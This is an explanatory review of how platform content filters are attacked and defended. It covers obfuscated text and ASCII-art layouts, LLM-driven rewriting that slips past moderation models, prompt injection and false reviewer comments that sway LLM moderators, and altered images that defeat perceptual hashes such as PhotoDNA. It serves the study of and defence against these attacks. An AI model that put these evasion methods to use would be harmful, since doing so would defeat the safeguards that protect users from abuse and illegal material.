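# Poisoning and evasion of AI content filters on large platforms: effects on removal accuracy, misinformation and advertiser boycotts

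## How automated content filters work and where they can be attacked

A content filter is software that decides, alone or with human reviewers, whether a post, account or advertisement breaks a platform's rules. Large platforms depend on these filters because people upload more than any staff could review. TikTok removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of uploads, and automated detection accounted for about 153 million of the removals, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

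Filters sometimes take down valid content (a wrong removal, or false positive) or leave up content that breaks the rules (a missed violation, or false negative). Both errors happen every day by accident, but some people also try to cause them. Spammers and sellers of banned goods disguise their posts so that they stay up, while rivals and harassers try to get other people's valid posts taken down. Their success depends on which parts of the filter they can reach.

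### The path of one post

Suppose a user uploads a short video with a title and on-screen text. Companies arrange the filtering steps differently, but the published descriptions from Meta, TikTok and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, have much in common.

An early check, which takes little computation, compares the video with material that the platform has already removed. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes a method called similarity learning, in which the system removes a new item that is identical or extremely close to an old one, or sends it to a person for confirmation. It is hard to decide how close a match must be. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health image, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a third version in which two changed words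 make the headline true. The filter should treat the screenshot like the original and leave the corrected version alone, although all three look nearly the same. An outsider can alter a copy until it no longer matches. The store of known material is harder to reach, but human decisions help determine what goes into it, and outsiders can influence some of those decisions.

If nothing matches, the video goes to a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely the content is to break a rule. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* lists keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio among the inputs. The uploader chooses all the images, text and sound that the classifier receives. At Meta, the model makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system acts on it by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human reviewer. The enforcement system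 needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. TikTok removes a video automatically only when confidence is high, mostly for clear-cut violations such as nudity, and passes other suspected violations to its staff.

Classifiers that check all uploads have to be fast, and therefore small. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, put TikTok's live models at a few hundred megabytes each, with a separate model for each type of violation. Platforms have begun to add large language models that also process images and can follow a written policy, and Meta is moving the same way. They need far more computing power than the small classifiers, and one way to limit the cost is to show them only suspicious videos. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a TikTok system in which a cheap "router" first compares each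 new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic. Only the remainder reaches the language model, which answers yes or no to the question of whether the video breaks a rule. The system then converts the model's raw values for the two answers, ℓ(yes) and ℓ(no), into a score:

score = e^ℓ(yes) / (e^ℓ(yes) + e^ℓ(no))

The language model thus acts as another classifier with a threshold. Wang and colleagues concede that the router carries a risk of missed detections. This matters to evaders because a video that looks unlike anything in the bank never reaches the stronger model. By contrast, *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system in which a language model writes a description of every video, at a cost of about $180 per million videos, and a filter uses the results to pick out risky videos for a second model to judge.

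Filters that use language models are also open, in principle, to indirect prompt injection, in which an uploader addresses instructions to the model within the submitted content. The prompt for ByteDance's second model, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, contains the video's title, the user's nickname and profile text, the transcribed speech and the on-screen text, all of which the uploader supplies. The system also samples frames instead of processing the whole video, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a violation confined to a single frame.

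One version of the ByteDance system retrieves the three most similar violations from a store of about 100,000 past cases and adds them to the prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a related design that decides new cases by a vote over past ones. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases. The system then logs real cases as it runs, and moderators audit a sample of the log. This lets the system adapt quickly to new kinds of violation, but it also turns users' uploads into precedents, and an attacker might try to plant misleading ones.

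Suppose our video gets a middling score and goes to a human reviewer. Meta orders its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, reviewers who lack the context for a decision can escalate the post to specialists. TikTok may also send videos with many views back to moderators. An uploader cannot choose the reviewer but can somewhat influence the wait, because a post that spreads slowly gets a lower priority.

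If the video stays up, other users can report it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes large platforms publish moderation data and offer appeals, has produced a public database of individual decisions. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for one TikTok removal lists harassment as the ground and the platform's own investigation as the trigger. Another Commission record from the same day, 18 May 2026, lists the same ground, but a user's report triggered that removal. Reports do not always lead to human review. When Meta's software can analyze a reported post, it acts on the post or leaves it alone without human involvement. Anyone with an account can file a report, including someone who knows that the post breaks no rules.

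When TikTok removes a post, it tells the uploader why and offers an appeal, which a moderator decides. People also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts at Meta, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Appeals can restore valid posts, but they also give rule-breakers a second chance and a little more information about what the platform allows.

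The decisions then become training data for the filter. Meta uses every reviewer's decision this way. Chen and colleagues report that at TikTok, a large model labels videos offline, and those labels train the smaller live filters. The system accepts a label automatically if the model's score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and people label everything in between. Staff check samples of the automatic labels, and labels that moderators correct after an appeal go back into training. The company decided against letting several models outvote a human labeler, because a second model usually gives the same answer as the first, including its mistakes. Training on these decisions exposes the filter to slow corruption, because someone who can manipulate enough reports, reviews or appeals may change how it later treats posts they never touched.

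### Counting the errors

Every decision falls into one of four groups: correct removals (true positives, TP), wrong removals (false positives, FP), missed violations (false negatives, FN) and valid posts left up (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision, the share of removed items that did break the rules: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the filter removed: TP / (TP + FN)
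- False positive rate, the share of valid items that the filter removed: FP / (FP + TN)
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) break the rules and 990,000 are valid. Its filter catches 90% of the violations, so it removes 9,000 and misses 1,000. It also wrongly removes 1% of the valid posts, or 9,900. Only 9,000 of its 18,900 removals are therefore correct, a precision of about 48%. Its accuracy is still 98.9% because it correctly leaves up 980,100 valid posts, but a filter that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 99%.

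The cause is the rarity of violations. If p is the share of posts that break the rules, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

With the same r and f but only 0.5% of posts breaking the rules, precision falls to about 31%. In a test set where half the items are violations, it rises to about 99%. Researchers often use such balanced sets, so the precision reported in a paper can be much higher than the same model would achieve on live traffic. Chen and colleagues tested a labeling agent on sexually suggestive videos, of which 737 were violations and 778 were valid. The agent reached 88% precision, with 67.5% recall and an 8.6% false positive rate. If only 1% of videos were violations, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 7%. TikTok does not use the agent to remove videos by itself, and the share of violations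 among live videos is not public, but the same calculation applies to any filter.

"Error rate" is ambiguous for the same reason. The filter in the million-post example wrongly removes 1% of valid posts, but 52% of its removals are wrong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, uses the false positive rate to measure excessive moderation and the false negative rate to measure insufficient moderation. Calculating the share of removals that were wrong from these rates also requires knowing how common violations are.

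### Moving the threshold

A platform can change its mix of errors without retraining the filter by moving the threshold. With a higher threshold, the filter acts only on higher scores, so it removes fewer valid posts but misses more violations. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. The table continues the example of a million posts. Its second row repeats the figures above, and the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

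| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Wrong removals | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,700 | 300 | 29,700 | 25% | 97.0% |
| Medium | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 98.9% |
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 990 | 88% | 99.6% |
| Very high | 4,000 | 6,000 | 99 | 98% | 99.4% |

The right row depends on the type of content. A platform might accept the first for material that sexually exploits children and the last for insults, where context matters more and a wrong removal silences ordinary speech. Many systems avoid part of this choice by using two thresholds. They automatically remove posts that score above the upper one and send those between the two to human reviewers, which requires more labor.

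The trade-off is harsher for real filters than for the invented one. Chen and colleagues measured the recall of TikTok's live models at the threshold where half of the flagged videos are real violations. It was 30.5% for sexually suggestive content, 57.4% for clickbait and 43.7% for inappropriate promotion. These categories are borderline, so filters probably do better on plainer violations. Yang and colleagues report that, in a simulation at ByteDance, adding the store of past cases raised recall from 51.1% to 53.6% for violations that the system would otherwise have missed, but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%.

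If evaders disguise enough posts to lower recall in the medium row from 90% to 60%, missed violations quadruple to 4,000, yet accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 98.6%. The platform can lower the threshold to catch some of the disguised posts, but it will then remove more valid posts by users who had no part in the attack.

### Evasion, poisoning and feedback weaponization

The main types of attack differ in what the attacker changes. In evasion, the attacker changes a piece of content so that a trained filter misjudges it, but leaves the filter unchanged. The altered content is called an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines as an input similar to the original that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the filter produces the output the attacker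 wanted.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels a filter learns from so that it later makes wrong decisions. The attacker may target a few chosen posts or try to shift the whole boundary between allowed and forbidden content, as spammers have tried to do with Gmail. A backdoor is an association, planted by poisoning, that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and later into the post that is meant to get past the filter.

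Feedback weaponization means abusing reports, ratings or similar signals to get legitimate users or content penalized. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's experience, Bursztein (2018) classes it as a form of data poisoning. However, a wave of false reports can bring down a valid post within hours, without any retraining. The reports poison the filter only if the platform later trains it on the wrongful removal. Bursztein advises platforms never to tie penalties directly to feedback, and to check first whether the feedback is authentic.

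Showing that one of these attacks took place requires evidence of what somebody did, such as coordinated reports or a disguise that serves no other purpose. A bad decision alone is not enough, because a video may have stayed up through an ordinary error or because the platform changed its rules to allow it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, and can calculate which small change to a post will lower its score most. A gray-box attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. NIST divides black-box evasion according to whether the attacker receives the model's scores or only its final decisions. Scores are far more useful, because they show whether a change helped even when the decision stayed the same. Recent black-box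 methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. With little or no access to the target, an attacker can also build a substitute model and develop the attack on that, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

An ordinary platform user is one of the worst-placed attackers in this scheme. The user learns only whether a post stayed up and perhaps why it was removed, and every failed test puts an account at risk. Bursztein recommends that platforms return as little information as possible, delay it, and limit how often anyone can try. Such limits have created a market in fake accounts and internet addresses, and they are hard to reconcile with the duty to give users reasons and appeals. Commercial moderation services are easier to probe. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to the five services they audited, without any inside access.

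White-box experiments are therefore best read as worst cases. Their success rates do not carry over directly to a live platform, where the attacker knows less and faces several layers of checks. Attackers may also not need such elaborate methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimization.

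## Disguising harmful posts so that text filters miss them

A text filter receives a post as a string of character codes. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The model calculates its score from those numbers and their order, so a disguise can work by changing the tokens while leaving the post looking much the same to readers.

The simplest disguise is a misspelled insult. Readers still recognize the word, but older filters that work with whole words convert every unfamiliar word into the same "unknown" symbol, so the insult is lost. Newer models split the misspelled word into fragments that they associate less strongly with abuse. Layout is also lost because text reaches the model line by line, so words that form a column on the screen lie far apart in the sequence. A filter that receives plain text gets no color or highlighting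 either. Coded words and paraphrases reach the filter intact, but it does not connect them with what the audience understands.

### Altered spelling and characters

In early 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is, with a public demonstration page. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine phrases from that page that scored between 79% and 91%. They misspelled the abusive words or broke them up with punctuation and spaces, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. An alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of altered words. The researchers also added "not" to the original phrases, which turned most of the insults into denials. Those versions still scored 65% to 84%, which suggests that the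 model responded more to abusive words than to the meaning of the sentence.

Google updated the service. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the test a year later, the same altered phrases scored between 38% and 94%. They also tried typos, numbers in place of letters, and added or missing spaces on seven classifiers from the research literature. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

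F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Removing all the spaces cut the scores of the five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, where 1 is perfect, because each comment became one long unknown word. The scores of two classifiers that used short runs of letters fell less, from 0.75 to about 0.55.

One defence is text normalization, which converts altered text back to a standard form before filtering. It can correct spelling, delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets. Gröndahl and colleagues found that a spell-checker raised one classifier's score on text with typos from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its 0.70 on clean text, but raised another's only from 0.23 to 0.43. Deleting all spaces from the training and test data protected the letter-based classifiers against spacing tricks and lowered their scores by at most 0.03. Normalization can also cause wrong removals, as Hosseini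 and colleagues warned about spell-checking, because an unusual spelling may be a name or a word from another language.

Adversarial training adds disguised examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It worked well in the 2018 tests when the disguise was predictable. When numbers replaced letters in a fixed pattern, one classifier's score recovered from 0.19 to 0.71. It barely helped word-based classifiers with comments that had their spaces removed, because the added examples would help only if the exact same comment appeared again.

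Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, confirmed that the 2017 examples no longer worked, but reported that their own best alteration got 86.8% of hateful text past detection. They tested tweets from 2014 and 2015, so the figure is a weak guide to present-day posts. Perspective also returned no score for some heavily altered text. One of their measures counts this as a success for the attacker, but a platform could instead send unscored text to a human reviewer.

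Simple alterations now work much less well against large language models. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard spelling and word-substitution attacks on thirteen moderation systems, some paid services and others downloadable models. Between 5% and 10% of the altered posts got past GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. About a third got past Perspective and Microsoft's Azure service, and 62% got past ShieldGemma 2B, a small Google model. The alterations did not cause all of these misses, since Perspective also missed between 6% and 38% of undisguised posts, depending on the category.

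### Added harmless words

A classifier that weighs evidence from a whole text will usually give it a lower abuse score when it contains more words typical of harmless posts. This is reasonable in many tasks, but Gröndahl and colleagues point out that an insult makes even a friendly comment abusive, and adding more friendly words need not change that.

The researchers appended 10 to 50 common English words to hateful comments. One word-based classifier fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and the letter-based ones fell from 0.75 to about 0.49. They then removed the spaces from each comment and added the word "love", which reduced all the word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less. The same changes lowered Perspective's scores for all nine of the 2017 phrases to below 40%, the service's upper limit for text "unlikely to be considered toxic".

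Adversarial training defended well against appended words and brought the classifier that had fallen to 0.27 back up to 0.68. Another option is to score each sentence separately and act on the worst one, so that a pleasant ending cannot offset an abusive beginning. An attacker can get around that by scattering the abuse through the harmless text, as long as readers can still pick it out.

### Visual layout

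ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into pictures or large, readable letters. *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) introduced ToxASCII, a test built from 269 ASCII-art fonts and 26 toxic phrases. The paper appeared at a 2025 workshop as *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against all ten language models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and against three dedicated toxicity detectors. The language models often decoded the letters as "hello world". By comparison, replacing characters with look-alikes succeeded 28% of the time on o1-preview and 100% on three of the other models.

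The models could often detect ASCII art even though they could not decode it. GPT-4o detected every example in the regular fonts. A platform could therefore block all ASCII art, though this would also block harmless uses. But GPT-4o's detection rate fell to 16% when the researchers built the letters from control markers, which models use internally to separate pieces of text, and to zero when they filled the letters with ordinary prose.

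Adversarial training on the regular fonts reduced the attack's success to 35% on a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 18% on a larger one. The training also helped against new fonts, but much less against new phrases, and the two special kinds of lettering still succeeded 96% of the time. A filter could instead analyze an image of the post as a reader would see it. Shrinking that image blurs the filler text and leaves the large letters, which character-recognition software can then try to read, but two common programs gave inconsistent results across fonts and phrases. Such a filter also has to check the filler text, or an attacker can hide abuse inside large, harmless letters. Models that accept images did no better, since they processed the filler text in a screenshot and missed the large letters.

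ASCII art is conspicuous and takes up a lot of space. Yang, Malloy and colleagues instead used formatting that ordinary users of Reddit, X, Discord, Stack Overflow or YouTube can apply. They mixed a harmful phrase of at most ten words into a five-star review and used position and emphasis to make it stand out. To find out which formats people could read, they first had 120 participants compare 108 combinations of placement, word-splitting and style. Then 250 people viewed samples of the 21 most legible combinations on their phones and typed out any harmful words they noticed. After a manual check of the answers, recognition ranged from 72% to 92%. The attacks used the ten combinations that at least 80% of people had recognized.

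The attacker's first attempt used the most legible combination. GPT-4o, which had caught 89% to 100% of the undisguised phrases depending on the category, caught only 2% to 4% of the disguised ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught none. Azure and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught the most, at 7% to 17%. When the attacker had up to three attempts and learned the result of each, detection fell below 1% across the thirteen systems, while human recognition stayed above 86%.

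The participants knew that they were looking for harmful language, so people scrolling through a feed would probably notice less of it. Participants reported harm in only about 3% of harmless texts. Much of the effect came from dilution, since mixing the phrase into a review without any emphasis got about 70% of posts past Perspective. Emphasis raised this to 99%. Yang, Malloy and colleagues separately tested four older and smaller classifiers, which still caught 12% to 16% of the posts after three attempts, although they had caught fewer of the undisguised phrases.

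No easy defence worked well. Changing the threshold helped little. If a platform stripped color and other formatting from posts, attackers could still use capital letters, which about 80% of people could follow. Instructions that warn a language model about the trick did not generalize well. Retraining small classifiers on disguised samples can help, but Yang, Malloy and colleagues conclude that developers need to build the layout rules into the model, which customers of a commercial service cannot do.

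### Coded vocabulary and paraphrase

People can also avoid a filter by agreeing on substitute words. In Chinese, where many words sound alike, a writer can replace a forbidden term with a homophone that readers recognize. Political activists on Weibo have done this to get around censors' keyword lists, according to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022). A platform therefore cannot treat coded language as proof of a violation, and a filter trained to penalize it may remove valid speech.

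The best evidence of such disguises on live platforms is *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Alibaba collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All of the posts had escaped moderation until users reported them, and a language model selected those that showed signs of deliberate disguise. The tricks included homophones, characters split into their components, inserted symbols and coded expressions, in posts that ranged from abuse to gambling and pornography. The collection shows that people get disguised posts past working filters, but not how often they succeed, because it contains no failed attempts.

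The team then let a language model improve on the human disguises. They sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and tricks. For each group, the model wrote a rewriting strategy, applied it to the posts and submitted the results to a second model that acted as moderator. It then judged how well the harmful meaning had survived, studied the failures and proposed a new strategy. The score of a strategy was

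score = (1/n) Σ b·c

where n is the number of posts in the group, b is 1 if the moderator passed the rewritten post and 0 if it did not, and c, between 0 and 1, rates how much of the harmful meaning remained. Multiplying the two stops the attacker from winning with a harmless rewrite. The system kept a new strategy only if the score rose.

After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten posts got past seven large models and were judged to have kept their meaning. The rate was about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 88.8% for GLM 5.1, the weakest of the seven. Rewritten posts got through least often when they contained abuse (62.5%) and most often when they contained pornography (91.7%). Three small models did worse than the large ones. Extra training on real moderation data lowered the attacker's success rate against one small model from 92.2% to 89.1% and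 did not help the other two, so training on past violations gave little protection against an attacker who kept adapting.

The same model rewrote the posts and judged whether they were still harmful. People who checked a sample agreed with 84% of its "still harmful" verdicts, which on its own would reduce the 80.3% to about 67%. Jian and colleagues report that the model missed harmful posts more often than it labeled harmless ones harmful, and they regard their figure as a lower bound. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) cites research in which labels from language models could not replace human labels but still ranked systems in roughly the right order. The ranking of the moderators is therefore probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

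### Instructions and arguments aimed at a language model reviewer

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) uses the term "policy-as-prompt" for moderation by a language model that receives the platform's written rules. According to the paper, the method is appealing because a moderator can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. The paper also lists prompt injection among the known ways to evade such systems and concludes that the method is not stable enough on its own.

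The weakness arises because most systems join the operator's instructions and the user's text into a single string, as *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) explains. The model then has no firm boundary between the rules it should follow and the material it should judge, so a post that contains something phrased like an instruction may influence the verdict. Restricting the model to a yes or no answer, as TikTok does, stops an attacker from making it write arbitrary text, but the attacker only needs it to give the wrong answer. The study examined documents that people upload to commercial assistants, so it does not establish that a platform's moderation model would follow instructions in a post.

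Attackers can mislead language models with persuasion as well as commands. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify social media posts as hateful or normal, then showed them a false comment from a supposed human reviewer who disagreed. Some comments only contradicted the model. Others shifted the definition of hate speech, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both. On one set of posts, the most damaging kind of comment reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%.

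On a second set, comments that combined both techniques reduced accuracy on normal posts by an average of 70% of its original value, compared with 23% for hateful posts. Most of the models were easier to mislead into removing a valid post than into missing a violation. Ordinary uploaders cannot write reviewers' comments, so this attack requires a dishonest reviewer or a stolen staff account. However, if a platform also gives its model the text of user reports or appeals, outsiders could try similar arguments there.

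Asking the models to reason explicitly and warning them about misleading feedback reduced the damage but did not end it. A platform can also keep a conventional classifier alongside the language model. It can still make mistakes, but it only produces a score and does not follow instructions, so commands hidden in a post should affect it less.

### Suppressing vulnerable parts of a model

The defences described so far change the text or the training data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, instead looked inside the classifier for the components that an attack exploits. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. They trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, to detect toxicity in Jigsaw, a dataset of comments by Wikipedia users,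 and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

They then ran a white-box attack that replaced words to reverse the model's decision, which succeeded on 33% to 69% of the texts. Using only the successful cases, they switched off one head at a time to find those whose removal corrected the most errors. The table compares switching off the two most vulnerable heads with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training here alters the numerical representation of the words during training, while augmentation adds attacked texts to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy on attacked texts, then accuracy on ordinary ones.

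| Model and data | No defence | Heads switched off | Adversarial training | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0% / 94.9% | 66.0% / 94.7% | 42.7% / 95.0% | 65.8% / 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0% / 94.5% | 73.1% / 93.9% | 69.0% / 94.9% | 59.1% / 83.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% / 82.3% | 29.1% / 81.4% | 35.0% / 83.2% | 45.3% / 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0% / 86.2% | 29.8% / 85.5% | 38.7% / 86.9% | 58.9% / 86.5% |

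On Jigsaw, switching off two heads appears to be the best defence and has almost no downside, but most of the successful attacks made valid comments look toxic rather than helping toxic ones evade the filter. The test set contained 583 toxic comments and 6,817 valid ones, and the attack succeeded on 5,026 texts for BERT and 2,415 for RoBERTa. Even if it had succeeded on every toxic comment, at least 88% of the successes against BERT and 76% of those against RoBERTa must have been on valid comments. Any change that makes a model less likely to label comments toxic will correct many of these errors.

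Switching off these heads weakens detection of ordinary toxicity, because on Jigsaw the most vulnerable head also contributes most to that detection. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the change lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of them were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply a loss of about 40 points of recall on undisguised toxic comments. The method may still help against smear attacks, which make valid posts look toxic. Its results on ToxiGen, where about half of the test statements were toxic, are more relevant to evasion, and it came last there.

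The researchers also applied it to Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model. Switching off one head corrected 37.3% of the successful attacks on ToxiGen, but they did not measure whether this worsened the model's performance on ordinary text.

### From test services to live platforms

All the experiments above ran on demonstration pages, paid services or downloaded models, though outside researchers have audited Twitch's live chat filter. On a large platform, the text model is only one of several checks. Keeping a disguised post readable can also hurt the attacker, because anyone who understands the post can report it, and Jian and colleagues obtained all 5,002 of their disguised posts from such reports.

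Experimenters also get far more feedback than ordinary users. Kahu and Ahuja obtained permission to send Perspective 50 queries a second and received a numerical score for most of them. Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail a filter's check. Such limits make it hard to carry out the Alibaba experiment's twelve rounds of rewriting on a live platform.

Limits on probing are less useful if the attacker can develop the attack on another model. Jian and colleagues found that rewrites developed against one moderator kept some of their effect on others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested Llama Guard 2 on the ToxiGen texts that had fooled the two smaller models, and it misclassified between 8% and 15% of them. Among the toxic statements alone, the ones relevant to evasion, it misclassified 31% to 42%. The layout attack of Yang, Malloy and colleagues usually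 worked on the first attempt and needed hardly any feedback. A live platform may in some respects be an easier target, because the fast models that check every upload are much smaller than many of the models in these experiments.

The share of disguised posts that get through all of a platform's checks therefore remains unknown. Estimating it would require counts of failed attempts, which only the platforms could supply.

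### Costs for valid posts

Evasion changes a platform's error figures even for posts that nobody disguised. Suppose that attackers reduce the recall of the filter in the million-post example from 90% to 50%. It now removes 5,000 of the 10,000 violations, and it still wrongly removes 9,900 valid posts. Its precision becomes

5,000 / (5,000 + 9,900) ≈ 34%

instead of about 48%, although it treats no valid post differently. Someone who saw only the precision might conclude that the filter had become harsher on valid speech. Total removals also fall from 18,900 to 14,900, which could give the impression of a cleaner platform.

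If the platform responds by lowering its threshold, it will remove more valid posts, as in the earlier table, and may still miss the disguised ones. The altered insults that Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2017 scored at most 20%, while Perspective gave most random and misspelled words 34%, so a threshold low enough to catch the insults would also have caught most of those words.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, analyze the choice of filter as a game in which the platform moves first and users adapt. Each user has a sincere message x, described by a list of numbers, and can attract attention by shifting it toward a harmful trend e. If the user posts a version z, the payoff is

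payoff = (z·e if the post stays up, otherwise 0) − c‖z − x‖²

where c is the cost of departing from the sincere message. Without a filter, the payoff is highest at z = x + e/(2c), so people who find it cheap to exaggerate move furthest. If the filter would remove that version but accepts the sincere one, the user retreats to the closest version that it allows.

Suppose harmfulness is a single number, the sincere message is x = 0.2, and e = c = 1. The user would like to post at 0.7. If a filter removes everything above 0.5, the user lowers the post to 0.5, and the "social distortion", the squared distance from the sincere message, falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A limit of 0.8 would not affect this user, and a limit of 0.1 would block even the sincere message.

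A filter thus reduces distortion most when its boundary runs through a crowded region, where many users are close enough to the boundary to hold back. But a boundary there also blocks the posts that many users would prefer to make. Ahmadi and colleagues treat this as a loss of free speech and limit the share of users it may affect. A platform generally cannot maximize both free speech and the reduction in distortion. In their simplest example, making the filter more lenient steadily increases the share of posts that stay up, while the reduction in distortion first grows and then shrinks.

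Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best compromise is NP-hard even when the filter is just a weighted sum with a cutoff, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their approximate method adds a penalty for blocked posts, and the platform can adjust the size of the penalty. They tested it only on synthetic data.

The model assumes that any change that gets a post past the filter also makes it milder. That fits a user who tones down a rant, but disguising a threat lowers its score without changing its message. Moving the boundary then puts pressure on people whose valid posts are borderline and may still miss the disguised threat. A platform has more to gain against disguised posts from normalizing text and analyzing posts as readers see them than from a stricter threshold.

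## Fooling filters that match images and videos to known material

Images and videos that a platform has removed tend to come back as copies, so platforms keep lists of known material and compare uploads with them. Perceptual hashing makes this comparison possible by reducing each picture to a short fingerprint, or hash, that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Comparing the files directly would miss most copies, because saving a photo at a different quality changes the data throughout the file. Two pictures match if the distance between their fingerprints is within a set limit. The limit works like a classifier's threshold, except that the filter acts on values below it.

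Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, name Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among the services that use PhotoDNA, mainly to find child sexual abuse images. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and has never published the full method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together how it probably works. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 gray pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures how the brightness changes in four directions within each square. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255. The distance between two fingerprints x and y is usually

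d = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Other systems produce a string of bits, and the distance is the number of bits that differ. Facebook released one, PDQ, as open-source software in 2019. Apple presented another, NeuralHash, in 2021 as part of a plan to check users' photos for abuse images. Apple dropped the plan after criticism, but the software is still on its devices.

### A small example

Suppose that fingerprints have 16 bits and that two pictures match if at most three bits differ.

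| File | Fingerprint | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | – | – |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1100 0100 | 2 | Correct match |
| Heavily edited copy | 1001 0011 0100 1111 | 5 | Missed copy |
| Unrelated holiday photo | 1010 0010 1110 0001 | 3 | Innocent match |

A limit of five bits would catch the edited copy, but it would also match many more unrelated pictures. Of the 65,536 possible fingerprints, 697 are within three bits of the listed one and 6,885 are within five. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over all fingerprints, the share matched by accident would rise from 1.1% to 10.5%. Longer lists also increase accidental matches. With 100 random entries, even the three-bit limit would match about two-thirds of unrelated pictures.

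Real fingerprints are much longer, so accidental matches are far rarer. No choice of limit can prevent a third kind of failure. If somebody puts the holiday photo on the list by mistake, the filter will correctly recognize every copy and remove it.

### Altered copies that no longer match

In an early study, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) made small changes to 10,000 images and altered the NeuralHash fingerprint of every one. The altered images averaged 0.9999 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original. This attack stopped as soon as one bit of the fingerprint changed, a difference that a filter accepting near matches would tolerate. When the researchers required at least half of the bits to change, the attack still succeeded every time, with an average similarity of 0.96.

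Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five common fingerprinting methods, including PDQ, and got more than 99.9% of images past them. Their attacker did not know how the methods worked but could calculate as many fingerprints as needed. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, report success rates at or close to 100% against PhotoDNA. Their attacks changed the images little visibly and took at most minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks affect the version in use.

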